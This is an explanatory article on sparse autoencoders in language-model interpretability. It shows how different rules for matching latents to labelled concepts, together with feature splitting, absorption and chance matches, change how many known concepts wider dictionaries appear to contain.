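# How the choice of matching rule changes the number of known concepts found in wider sparse autoencoders

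## What does it mean for a dictionary to contain a known concept?

A neural network such as a language model converts each piece of its input into a long vector of numbers, called activations, and passes that vector from layer to layer. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, since a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for those properties overlap. A popular tool for separating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, shallow network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to something a person could name.

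Two equations define it. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The vector $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, one for each latent, and $M$ is usually far larger than $n$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, together with a bias, determines when latent $i$ fires. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The oldest design uses a ReLU, which zeroes negative values. A JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold learned separately for each latent, and a TopK function keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, and many designs add a penalty on the number of active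 latents or the size of their activations.

Width, also called dictionary size, is $M$. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. The two can vary almost independently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE with 768 latents, about 35 of which fire on a typical token (a word or word fragment), and another with 98,304 latents, about 44 of which fire.

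SAE training uses no labels, so checking whether the dictionary has a latent for a known concept, such as a word's first letter or a bird's belly, requires outside information. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, reserves the word "latent" for what the SAE learned, to avoid confusion with the conceptual features that the language model may represent. The difficulty is in matching the latents to those features.

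### Concept lists and two kinds of recall

The outside information is a concept list, which is a fixed set of named properties, each with examples labelled as having or lacking that property. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as the set of examples to which it applies. A latent can then be compared directly with a concept, because a latent also picks out a set of examples, those on which it fires.

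Lists of known concepts get their labels from different sources. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the 26 possible first letters of a word, so the spelling determines the label. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) has 35 yes-or-no tasks. Some involve telling from a short biography whether its subject has a given job, and the others cover product categories, sentiment, human and programming languages, and news topics. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses 312 attributes of colour, shape and pattern that human annotators marked on photographs of birds. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies a language model trained on chess transcripts. One concept is "There is a white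 knight on f3". There are 768 such concepts, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and the moves of the game determine every label exactly.

Latents for concepts that aren't on the list also don't count toward a dictionary's score, and a wrong label lowers the score of a latent that correctly detects its concept.

Now take one latent and one concept, and treat the latent as a detector that answers yes whenever it fires. Its precision $P$ is the share of its firings that land on positive examples of the concept. Its activation recall $R$ is the share of the concept's positive examples on which it fires. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

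$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which is high only when both are high. A latent that fires on 60 of 100 positive examples and on 20 negative ones has a precision of 0.75, an activation recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67.

Concept recall belongs to a whole dictionary. It is the share of a fixed concept list $C$ for which the dictionary has a match under a stated rule. If $s(c)$ is the score that the rule assigns to concept $c$, and $\tau$ is the cut-off for a match,

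$$\text{concept recall} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\left[s(c) \ge \tau\right].$$

A dictionary can have high concept recall even when its activation recall has gaps. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that detects tokens starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but does not fire on the token "short". At an F1 cut-off of 0.8, the letter S counts as found and adds as much to concept recall as a letter with a perfect detector.

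Some studies use no cut-off and average the best scores over the list instead. Karvonen and colleagues do this for chess and call the result coverage. The average and the share can move in different directions, as three concepts with invented scores are enough to show:

| | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Best F1, "starts with S" | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Best F1, "biography of a nurse" | 0.60 | 0.72 |
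| Best F1, "written in French" | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Mean best F1 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Concept recall, cut-off 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Concept recall, cut-off 0.7 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Concept recall, cut-off 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The mean falls slightly, but concept recall calculated from the same six scores stays flat, doubles or drops to zero depending on the cut-off. Every small change in detection quality affects the mean, even if no user would care about it. Concept recall changes only when a score crosses the chosen cut-off, so neither measure can be calculated from the other.

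### Rules that match one latent

The most direct rule gives each concept the F1 of its best latent:

$$s_{\text{single}}(c) = \max_i F_1(y_c, z_i), \qquad z_i(x) = \mathbf{1}\left[f_i(x) > t \cdot f_i^{\max}\right].$$

In this formula, $y_c$ holds the labels, $z_i$ records whether latent $i$ fires, and $f_i^{\max}$ is that latent's largest activation in the data. The firing threshold $t$ is also a choice. Klotz and colleagues set it to zero, so any positive activation counts. In the chess work, Karvonen and colleagues try ten values from 0 to 0.9 and keep the best, which is typically 0.2 or lower. Because the formula measures only how firing and label co-occur, a latent for a species with a striped belly can be mistaken for a latent for striped bellies if the photographs contain few other striped birds.

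A latent can also match a concept by chance. A latent that fires on every example has an activation recall of 1 and a precision equal to the concept's frequency $\pi$, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, which is 0.33 for a concept present in a fifth of the examples. A wider dictionary also has more latents that could match a concept by chance. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues subtract a chance baseline, which is the score that an untrained SAE with random weights reaches under the same rule. In a comparison across widths, the untrained SAE needs to be as wide as the trained one.

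Directions offer another way to match. A linear probe is a classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a concept in the activations, and its weight vector $p_c$ points from the negative examples towards the positive ones. The cosine rule looks for the latent whose direction $v_i$ lies closest to it:

$$s_{\cos}(c) = \max_i \frac{v_i \cdot p_c}{\lVert v_i \rVert\,\lVert p_c \rVert}.$$

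Either the encoder or the decoder direction can serve as $v_i$. Chanin and colleagues use the encoder direction, but only to choose a latent, which they then grade by precision, recall and F1. A high cosine alone means that the dictionary holds a direction close to the one a supervised classifier would use. It does not guarantee that the latent fires at the right times, especially when $v_i$ is the decoder direction, because a latent can write exactly the right direction while its encoder misses some of the examples. Cut-offs also transfer badly between models. Leask and colleagues, who compare latents across dictionaries by cosine similarity without probes, settled on 0.7 for their GPT-2 SAEs and 0.4 for those from Gemma Scope.

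### Rules that credit several latents

A single-latent rule assumes that if a dictionary contains a concept, one latent represents it. Feature splitting breaks that assumption because several more specific latents in a wider dictionary replace one broad latent from a narrow dictionary. For example, Chanin and colleagues found that a Gemma Scope SAE had one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L".

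In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent represents the concept there. On the word "short", for example, a latent for that word fires and supplies the information that it starts with S, while the general "starts with S" latent does not fire.

In k-sparse probing, a classifier may read $k$ latents at once. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues first average each latent's activation over the tokens of a text. They then select the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, fit a logistic regression on those latents alone, and test it on new texts. With $S_k$ for the selected latents, and fitted weights $w_i$ and bias $b$, the score is

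$$s_k(c) = \text{accuracy of } \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{i \in S_k} w_i f_i(x) + b > 0\Big] \text{ against } y_c.$$

They run this with $k$ equal to 1, 2 and 5. Chanin and colleagues instead choose the latents by the size of their weights in a probe trained with a sparsity penalty. They also use the method to detect splitting, counting an additional latent as part of a split if it raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03.

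A variant with $k=1$ comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, who fit a separate probe on every latent for each of 61 tasks and keep the lowest cross-entropy loss,

$$\ell(c) = \min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y_c \log g(w a_i + b) + (1-y_c)\log\left(1-g(w a_i + b)\right)\big],$$

where $g$ is the logistic function and a lower value means a better match. The quantity $a_i$ is the latent's value before the activation function. A latent can therefore earn credit on inputs where it does not fire at all.

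All these probes give evidence that a classifier trained on labels can predict the label from a few latents. This criterion is more lenient than the F1 rule, even when $k$ is 1, because the probe sets its own threshold and can give a latent a negative weight. For example, a latent for English text may help the probe detect French when the latent is inactive.

Coalition matching allows several latents without any fitted weights. Klotz and colleagues treat a group $S_c$ of latents as firing whenever at least one member fires, which is a logical OR:

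$$s_{\text{OR}}(c) = F_1\Big(y_c,\; \bigvee_{i \in S_c} z_i\Big).$$

They build the group greedily, starting with the latent that best fits the concept's positive examples. They then remove the examples that this latent covers, look for the latent that best fits the rest, and stop when another member no longer improves the group's F1 or the group reaches its maximum size, which is three in their main experiments. For choosing members, they recommend a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because under an OR a later member can add positive examples that an earlier one missed but cannot remove its false positives. (Their formula for the overall score shows a logical AND, but the algorithm uses OR.) In the chess study, Karvonen and colleagues had already used a looser rule of the same type, which adds every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for a board property and sets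 no limit on the group's size.

The evidence for a coalition is that its pooled firings cover the labelled examples with few false positives. An OR suits a concept that has split into subtypes, such as uppercase and lowercase L, but it suits conjunctions poorly. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a striped belly, which has split into one latent for stripes and another for the belly region. An OR of those two latents would also fire on a bird with striped wings. Zhang and colleagues combine latents with an AND, so a group is active only when all its members fire. This works for the striped belly but fails for the letter L.

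### Explanations and interventions

Another family of rules starts from the latent and looks for a concept. In the SAEBench version, a language model reads passages on which latent $i$ fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. A judge, also a language model, then receives the description and $n$ passages and predicts which of them activate the latent. With $z_{ij}$ for whether latent $i$ fires on passage $j$ and $\hat{z}_{ij}$ for the prediction,

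$$s_{\text{expl}}(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{z}_{ij} = z_{ij}\right].$$

Karvonen and colleagues use 14 passages per latent, ten of them random. If none of the random passages activated the latent, a judge that always answered no would be right about 71% of the time, so scores need to be compared with that baseline.

A high score is evidence that an English description predicts when the latent fires. Measuring concept recall also requires comparing the descriptions with the concept list, and matching from concept to description may give a different result than matching from description to concept. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on all tigers, and so turns up in a search for "tiger", but also fires on all cars. Descriptions can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop".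 The explanation "stop" scores well for this latent, although it covers many passages where the latent is inactive. They call this good recall and poor precision, using the terms to measure how well an explanation matches a latent. In the rest of this section, recall and precision measure how well a latent matches a concept.

Interventions replace correlation with a deliberate change. Klotz and colleagues change the input. They edit a photograph so that one attribute differs, turning a solid breast into a spotted one, and check whether the coalition for "spotted" switches on and the coalition for "solid" switches off. If $\delta$ is 1 when a coalition switches on, −1 when it switches off and 0 otherwise, then

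$$\text{TAPAScore} = \overline{\delta}_{\text{added}} - \overline{\delta}_{\text{removed}},$$

where the bars denote averages over image pairs and the name abbreviates "targeted attribute perturbation alignment score".

Other tests change the latents themselves, and SAEBench has three that bear on matching. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the experimenter trains a probe for each of several classes, sets the latents matched to class $i$ to zero, and records the accuracy $A_{i,j}$ of the probe for class $j$, whose accuracy was $A_j$ before. Written so that higher is better,

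$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

A good match damages its own class and leaves the others alone. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a classifier trained on skewed data, for instance biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The experimenter zeroes the latents matched to gender and measures how much of the possible improvement in recognising professions follows:

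$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where the oracle is a probe trained directly on professions. The third test, RAVEL, copies selected latent values from one entity to another, say from Tokyo to Paris. Its score averages two things, whether the language model now places Paris in Japan and whether it still answers that Parisians speak French.

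TPP and SCR show that a probe depends on the matched latents, and RAVEL shows that the language model's own output depends on them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks such claims, placing a successful probe near the bottom and an intervention with a measured change in behaviour near the top. But any intervention on latents first needs a procedure for choosing which ones to change, and a poor choice can make a well-represented concept look absent.

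### Open suites with several widths

Comparing widths requires families of SAEs that differ in little besides width. Three public suites provide most of these families, and all include SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output.

| Suite | Language model | Widths | Training text per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small SAEs of Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 768 to 98,304, in eight steps | 300 million tokens |
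| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 16k to 1M, in seven steps at one layer of each model | 4 to 16 billion tokens |
| SAEBench | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12; Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 4k, 16k, 65k | 500 million tokens |

Gemma Scope's widths are powers of two, so 16k means 16,384 latents and 1M means 1,048,576. Lieberum and colleagues trained their widest dictionaries on four times as much text as their narrowest, whereas the other two suites use the same amount for every width. Of the three, only SAEBench was built to compare designs. Its more than 200 SAEs cover seven architectures, including the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained so that nested prefixes of the dictionary each reconstruct the activations. This training keeps general latents in place. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer collection that extends JumpReLU SAEs to every layer of the Gemma 3 models,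 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

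## How can the same dictionaries seem to gain and lose concepts as they widen?

Suppose someone widens a dictionary by adding new latents and leaves every old latent exactly as it was. A rule that gives each concept the score of its best latent now takes a maximum over a larger set, so for widths $M' > M$

$$\max_{i \le M'} s_i(c) \;\ge\; \max_{i \le M} s_i(c).$$

If a wider dictionary contains every latent in the narrower one, no concept's score can fall, and neither can concept recall at any cut-off. So if recall falls as width grows, the wide dictionary must lack some of the narrow one's latents. This can happen because researchers normally train each width from scratch, and the training objective doesn't require the wide dictionary to contain the narrow one.

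The argument holds only if the old latents also fire on the same inputs as before. In a TopK SAE, latents compete for $k$ places, so a new latent can stop an old one from firing even though the old one's weights have not changed. The argument also covers only scores that are a plain maximum. A coalition built greedily may start from a new latent and end up as a worse group than before. A score with a chance baseline subtracted can fall simply because the baseline rises with width.

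Retraining an SAE also changes some of its latents when the width stays the same. Shi and colleagues cite a control in which Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs of width 3,072 from independent random starts. For 94% of the latents in one SAE, the other had a latent with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A new start therefore replaces a small share of latents at that width. That is enough to remove one or two matches from a list of 26 letters, so small drops between single training runs are weak evidence about width.

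### One concept split five ways

In an invented example, the concept "names an animal" has 1,000 positive examples, split equally among mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and insects. In the narrow dictionary, one latent fires on 800 of the positives and on 200 negatives, so its precision, activation recall and F1 are all 0.80. In the wide dictionary, five latents replace it, one for each kind of animal. Each fires on 190 of its own 200 positives and on 10 negatives, and no two latents fire on the same example. Every rule below uses these same firings, and the probe rows assume a test set with 1,000 negatives.

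| Rule | Narrow | Wide | Verdict on the wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the best latent, cut-off 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.32 | concept lost |
| F1 of an OR of up to three latents, cut-off 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.71 | concept kept |
| F1 of an OR of up to five latents, cut-off 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.95 | concept kept |
| Accuracy of a one-latent probe, cut-off 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.59 | concept lost |
| Accuracy of a five-latent probe, cut-off 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.95 | concept kept |
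| Precision of the best latent, cut-off 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.95 | concept gained |

Together, the wide dictionary's five latents detect animals better than the old latent did. They find 950 of the positives and make 50 mistakes, while the old latent found 800 and made 200. But the single-latent F1 falls by more than half, because a latent that covers only one of the five kinds of animal cannot have an activation recall above 0.2.

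At an F1 cut-off of 0.7, a concept counts as lost even if it splits cleanly into just two equal kinds. When a concept divides perfectly into $q$ equal kinds, each latent has a precision of 1, an activation recall of $1/q$ and an F1 of $2/(q+1)$, which is 0.67 for two kinds. Uneven splits lower the best latent's F1 by less. For example, a latent that keeps 80% of the positives, with no false alarms, still has an F1 of 0.89.

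An OR of $m$ such latents has an F1 of $2m/(q+m)$, which stays above 0.7 as long as $q$ is below about $1.86m$. With a limit of three latents, the concept is therefore still found when it splits into five equal kinds, but not when it splits into six. Allowing more latents in the OR raises the width at which the concept is lost, but under any fixed limit it is eventually lost if splitting continues.

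The rule that requires only precision above 0.9 errs in the opposite direction. It doesn't count the positives a latent misses, so a latent that fires only on a single bird passes with perfect precision. Latents in wider dictionaries tend to be more specific, which makes them more likely to pass. The chess rule of Karvonen and colleagues pools every latent with a precision of at least 0.95. In this example, its F1 would rise from 0 in the narrow dictionary, where no latent qualifies, to 0.95 in the wider one.

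The cosine rule depends on what the split latents write. Suppose each one writes the general animal direction $u$ plus a direction $v_i$ for its own kind, where the $v_i$ have the same length as $u$ and are orthogonal to it and to each other. Then

$$\cos(u + v_i,\; u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71.$$

At a cut-off of 0.7, the cosine rule finds the concept in all five latents, although each is inactive on four fifths of the animals. If the $v_i$ were 3% longer, the rule would find the concept in none of the latents. The cosine also depends on the reference direction. A probe that points from the average negative example to the average positive example includes a fifth of each $v_i$ as well as $u$, which raises the cosine to 0.77.

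Real splits may not follow categories that a person could name. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Makelov and colleagues that in GPT-2 small, at least ten latents divide a simple yes-or-no property of word position among themselves. Each fires on a small set of prompts with no evident theme, and the sets hardly overlap. A coalition capped at three latents would probably miss most of them.

### The holes that absorption leaves

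Under absorption the general latent survives with gaps. Let its precision be 1, and let more specific latents absorb a fraction $a$ of the positives. Its activation recall is then $1-a$, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2(1-a)}{2-a}.$$

The score falls slowly at first, since absorbing a tenth of the positives lowers it by only 0.05. For a cut-off $\tau$, the concept counts as found until the absorbed fraction $a$ reaches $2(1-\tau)/(2-\tau)$. The latent reaches this limit when it fails to fire on two thirds of its examples for a cut-off of 0.5, 46% for 0.7, and 18% for 0.9.

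A precision rule gives this latent a perfect score throughout, and a rule based on the decoder cosine can give it a nearly perfect one. Coalitions help if only a few latents absorb the missing positives. When one latent has absorbed them all, an OR of the two latents restores the F1 to 1. When 40 latents have each absorbed 1% of the concept's positives, the best OR of three raises the F1 only from 0.75 to 0.77.

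Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a toy model small enough to inspect completely. Its four features are orthogonal unit-length directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 is present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each, and each input is the sum of the features present. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million such inputs. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then let feature 1 occur only with feature 0, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", and kept everything else the same, including feature 1's 5% frequency. This time the latent for feature 0 fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the latent for feature 1 output the sum of both directions.

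The SAE had exactly one latent per feature, so a shortage of latents cannot explain the result. Feature 1 is present in a fifth of the cases where feature 0 occurs, so $a = 0.2$ in the formula and the general latent's F1 is 0.89. At most cut-offs, feature 0 would count as found.

The cause is the sparsity penalty, and Chanin and colleagues show it with a short calculation. Let $u$ be the parent direction and $v$ the child direction, and let a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 set the degree of absorption. The encoder rows are $u - \delta v$ for the parent latent and $v$ for the child latent. The decoder directions are $u$ and $v + \delta u$. On an input that contains only the parent, the parent latent has activation 1 and the child latent 0. On an input that contains both, the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

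$$(1-\delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v.$$

It is exact for every $\delta$, so the reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer one value over another. The penalty on the sum of activations does. If both features occur with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent alone with probability $p_{10}$, its expected value is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10},$$

which is lowest at full absorption. With the toy model's frequencies it drops from 0.30 to 0.25.

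Shi and colleagues object that the calculation compares solutions within one hand-picked family and lets the child's decoder direction grow longer without penalty. The objection about length matters little. If every decoder direction must have unit length, the child latent needs an activation of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to compensate, and the sparsity penalty for a joint input is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Determining whether a better solution exists outside the family requires a more general theory.

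Real features vary in strength, and Chanin and colleagues found that this makes absorption partial. When they let the strength of feature 0 vary a little, its latent fired weakly on inputs with both features. It fired at 0.22 when both had strength 1, and did not fire when feature 0 dropped to 0.75. The weak activation is a hit if the firing threshold is zero but a miss if the threshold is 30% of the latent's maximum. In another variant, feature 1 appeared without feature 0 in 5% of cases, and feature 0's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features. The measured amount of absorption therefore depends partly on the choice of firing threshold.

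In the same calculation, a latent can match a concept by decoder cosine but not by encoder cosine. At full absorption, the parent latent's decoder still points exactly along $u$, while its encoder, $u - v$, has a cosine of 0.71 with $u$. With ten such absorbed children, the encoder cosine would fall to $1/\sqrt{11}$, or 0.30, while the decoder cosine would still be 1.

Width matters because a dictionary can absorb a parent only into children that have their own latents. An SAE too narrow to have a latent for the word "short" has to use the general latent for S on that word. Each specific latent that a wider dictionary adds creates another case where the general latent can fail to fire.

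### Why training favours splitting and absorption

Recent theory suggests that these are properties of good solutions, and that more careful training would not remove them. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studied the ideal version of the problem, in which an optimiser may choose any non-negative activations and unit-length decoder directions that minimise squared error plus a penalty on total activation. Dorrell derived a condition that every optimum must satisfy. For a pair of latents $i$ and $j$, let $\bar z_j$ be the activation of $j$ minus its average, and look only at inputs on which $i$ is off. Then $-\cos\theta_{ij}$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between their decoder directions, must lie within the range of

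$$\frac{\bar z_j}{\left|\min \bar z_j\right|}.$$

Now let $i$ be "dog" and $j$ be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. The condition can then hold only if the cosine is 1, meaning the two latents point in the same direction. So no optimum can contain both a complete "dog" latent and a separate "labrador" latent.

Mutually exclusive latents, such as "Labrador" and "poodle", avoid this difficulty. They satisfy the condition if their directions are orthogonal or if each is off at least half the time. Splitting "dog" into breeds produces mutually exclusive latents. Absorption does too, because it leaves "dog" to mean any dog whose breed has no latent of its own. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as splitting with a leftover category.

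Dorrell checked the condition on an ordinary SAE from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of web text used for training. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words, which are rare in English, fired so often on French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. Concept lists often come from specialised text, so the overlaps that a matching rule finds there may differ from those that shaped the dictionary. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it applies to an ideal encoder, so passing it is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that a real SAE has reached an optimum.

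Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give a different account in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their loss has no sparsity penalty, because the activation function supplies the sparsity. They prove that if a dictionary can have one latent for all breeds of dog, it can also have one for border collies and another for the remaining breeds. They also prove that such patterns correspond to partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. Training can get stuck at these points even though a better solution exists.

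Under Dorrell's account, better optimisation would lead towards absorption, while under Tang and colleagues' account it might lead away from absorption. The toy model better supports Dorrell's account, because absorption appeared in an easy problem with ample data and lowered the training loss. Tang and colleagues also approximate their loss by considering only inputs with one active feature, which leaves out cases where a parent and child feature occur together.

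An SAE with enough latents can lower its penalty by giving every input its own. Suppose an input activates two latents with orthogonal unit directions, each at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent pointing straight at the input would reconstruct it equally well with an activation of only 1.41. Dorrell shows that splitting can stop before every input has its own latent only when many inputs lie on the same ray, meaning that they point in the same direction from the decoder's bias and differ only in distance. According to the conference abstract of *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, larger SAEs can stop splitting once they have clustered the data along such rays. Language model activations come from hundreds of millions of tokens in different contexts, and the widest public dictionaries have about a million latents, so the theory gives little reason to expect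 that a general latent is safe from splitting at any width now in use.

A concept can also split with no hierarchy at all if the network represents it in more than one dimension. The months of the year, for instance, form a ring in the activations of the language model Mistral-7B. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how many latents it takes to reconstruct such a feature to within an error $\varepsilon$. If the feature has $r$ dimensions and strength $t$, and at most $k < r$ of its latents may fire together, the number is at least

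$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(r-k)/k}$$

for some constant $C$. With two dimensions and one active latent, halving the error doubles the minimum in this bound. In an existing SAE for Mistral-7B they selected 77 latents for their responses to names of months. The 12 that contribute most to the representation of months account for only 28% of the activation within that set.

Allowing more latents to fire together does not remove the incentive. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that even when a dictionary has one latent for each dimension, and so can reconstruct the feature perfectly, any additional direction between them lowers the expected loss under a penalty on total activation. The penalty makes every activation slightly too small, and an input halfway between two latents is affected by both shortfalls. A latent pointing between them can correct the error while adding less to the loss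 than the error did. The proof assumes inputs spread evenly over a sphere, a moderate penalty and ideal activations, and it does not extend to TopK SAEs. However, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a 12-feature toy model with BatchTopK, a TopK variant that selects the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs.

A wider dictionary can split a concept into finer latents even if the network doesn't make those distinctions itself. Shi and colleagues describe an example in which Makelov and colleagues drew data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two latents, across a wide range of penalty strengths. The number of latents that respond to a concept is therefore poor evidence of how finely the network divides it.

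### Matches that arise by chance

Splitting and absorption mostly make wide dictionaries look worse under a single-latent rule, but chance makes them look better because each additional latent is another candidate for the maximum score.

For directions the effect is easy to calculate. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the largest of $M$ such values is near

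$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{n}}.$$

In Gemma 2 2B, where $n$ is 2,304, the formula gives 0.092 for 16k latents and 0.110 for 1M, though it overestimates by up to a tenth at these sizes. Making the dictionary 64 times wider adds less than 0.02, and both values are far below a cut-off of 0.4 or 0.7. But the Gemma Scope latent that absorbs S on the word "short" has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, so a cosine rule with a cut-off low enough to include such latents would be close to accepting random ones.

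The calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly over all the dimensions, but real activations are not. If the relevant directions lay within 200 dimensions, the two figures would be 0.31 and 0.37. The formula can also be used to check published scores. In a synthetic benchmark with 768 dimensions and 16,000 latents, Tang and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.205 between each true feature and its best match in a ReLU SAE, while the formula gives about 0.16 for random directions.

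Rules based on firing have a chance level above zero even without a search over many latents. A latent that always fires has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set, and it passes a cut-off of 0.5 for any concept present in at least a third of the examples. A dictionary needs only one such latent to produce these matches, so this part of the chance level hardly depends on width.

Choosing the best latent adds a part that does. Imagine $M$ latents that have nothing to do with a concept and fire at random on half of $N$ examples, half of which are positive. Each has an expected accuracy of 0.5, but the best of them will reach roughly

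$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{N}}$$

on those examples. With 100 examples that is 0.72 for 16k latents and 0.76 for 1M. With 1,000 examples it is 0.57 and 0.58. Wider dictionaries gain more from this because they offer more lucky candidates, and small test sets make the luck larger. The cure is to choose the latent on one set of examples and score it on another, where a merely lucky latent falls back to 0.5. A single-latent F1 carries the inflation whenever the same labels serve for both.

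Testing on fresh examples still leaves some chance matches. A random direction that happens to align partly with the concept's direction carries some information about the concept, so it also beats chance on new examples. Suppose a concept shifts the activations by ten standard deviations of the noise, so that a linear probe makes almost no errors. If the best chance match has a cosine of 0.092 with the concept's direction in the narrower dictionary and 0.110 in the wider one, these latents would classify about 68% and 71% of new examples correctly. With a cut-off of 70%, the wider dictionary would seem to have gained a concept through chance alone. Only a comparison with random dictionaries of the same width can identify such matches.

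### Dictionaries with nearly random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made such a comparison with partly random dictionaries. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. A "frozen decoder" keeps its random initial directions, so training changes only when each latent fires. A "soft-frozen decoder" lets each direction move as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. A "frozen encoder" keeps its random encoder directions, so training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

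In 2,304 dimensions a soft-frozen dictionary has practically no chance of containing a particular direction chosen in advance. Korznikov and colleagues put the probability below $10^{-315}$, assuming that the direction is unrelated to the random start. If a score measures how well the dictionary has captured the network's own directions, it should collapse. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

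| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probe accuracy, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probe accuracy, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs, drops sharply when the decoder is fully frozen. One-latent probing hardly changes, with a gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder. The gap is smaller for JumpReLU SAEs, at 0.704 against 0.702. The soft-frozen decoder does not affect RAVEL, and the score for how well a written description predicts a latent's firing barely differs, at 0.88 against 0.90. With five latents, the probe separates trained from random somewhat better, by 0.05 for both designs.

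Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, which is a little too strong. The trained SAEs were significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 of 30 comparisons, and at layer 19 the gap to the best restricted version widened to between 0.05 and 0.08. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7. The restricted versions are also partly trained. A version with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, which may have learned to activate on useful inputs even though the decoder's directions are arbitrary. The experiment does show that a one-latent probe accuracy near 0.7 is no evidence that the dictionary has learned a direction for the concept.

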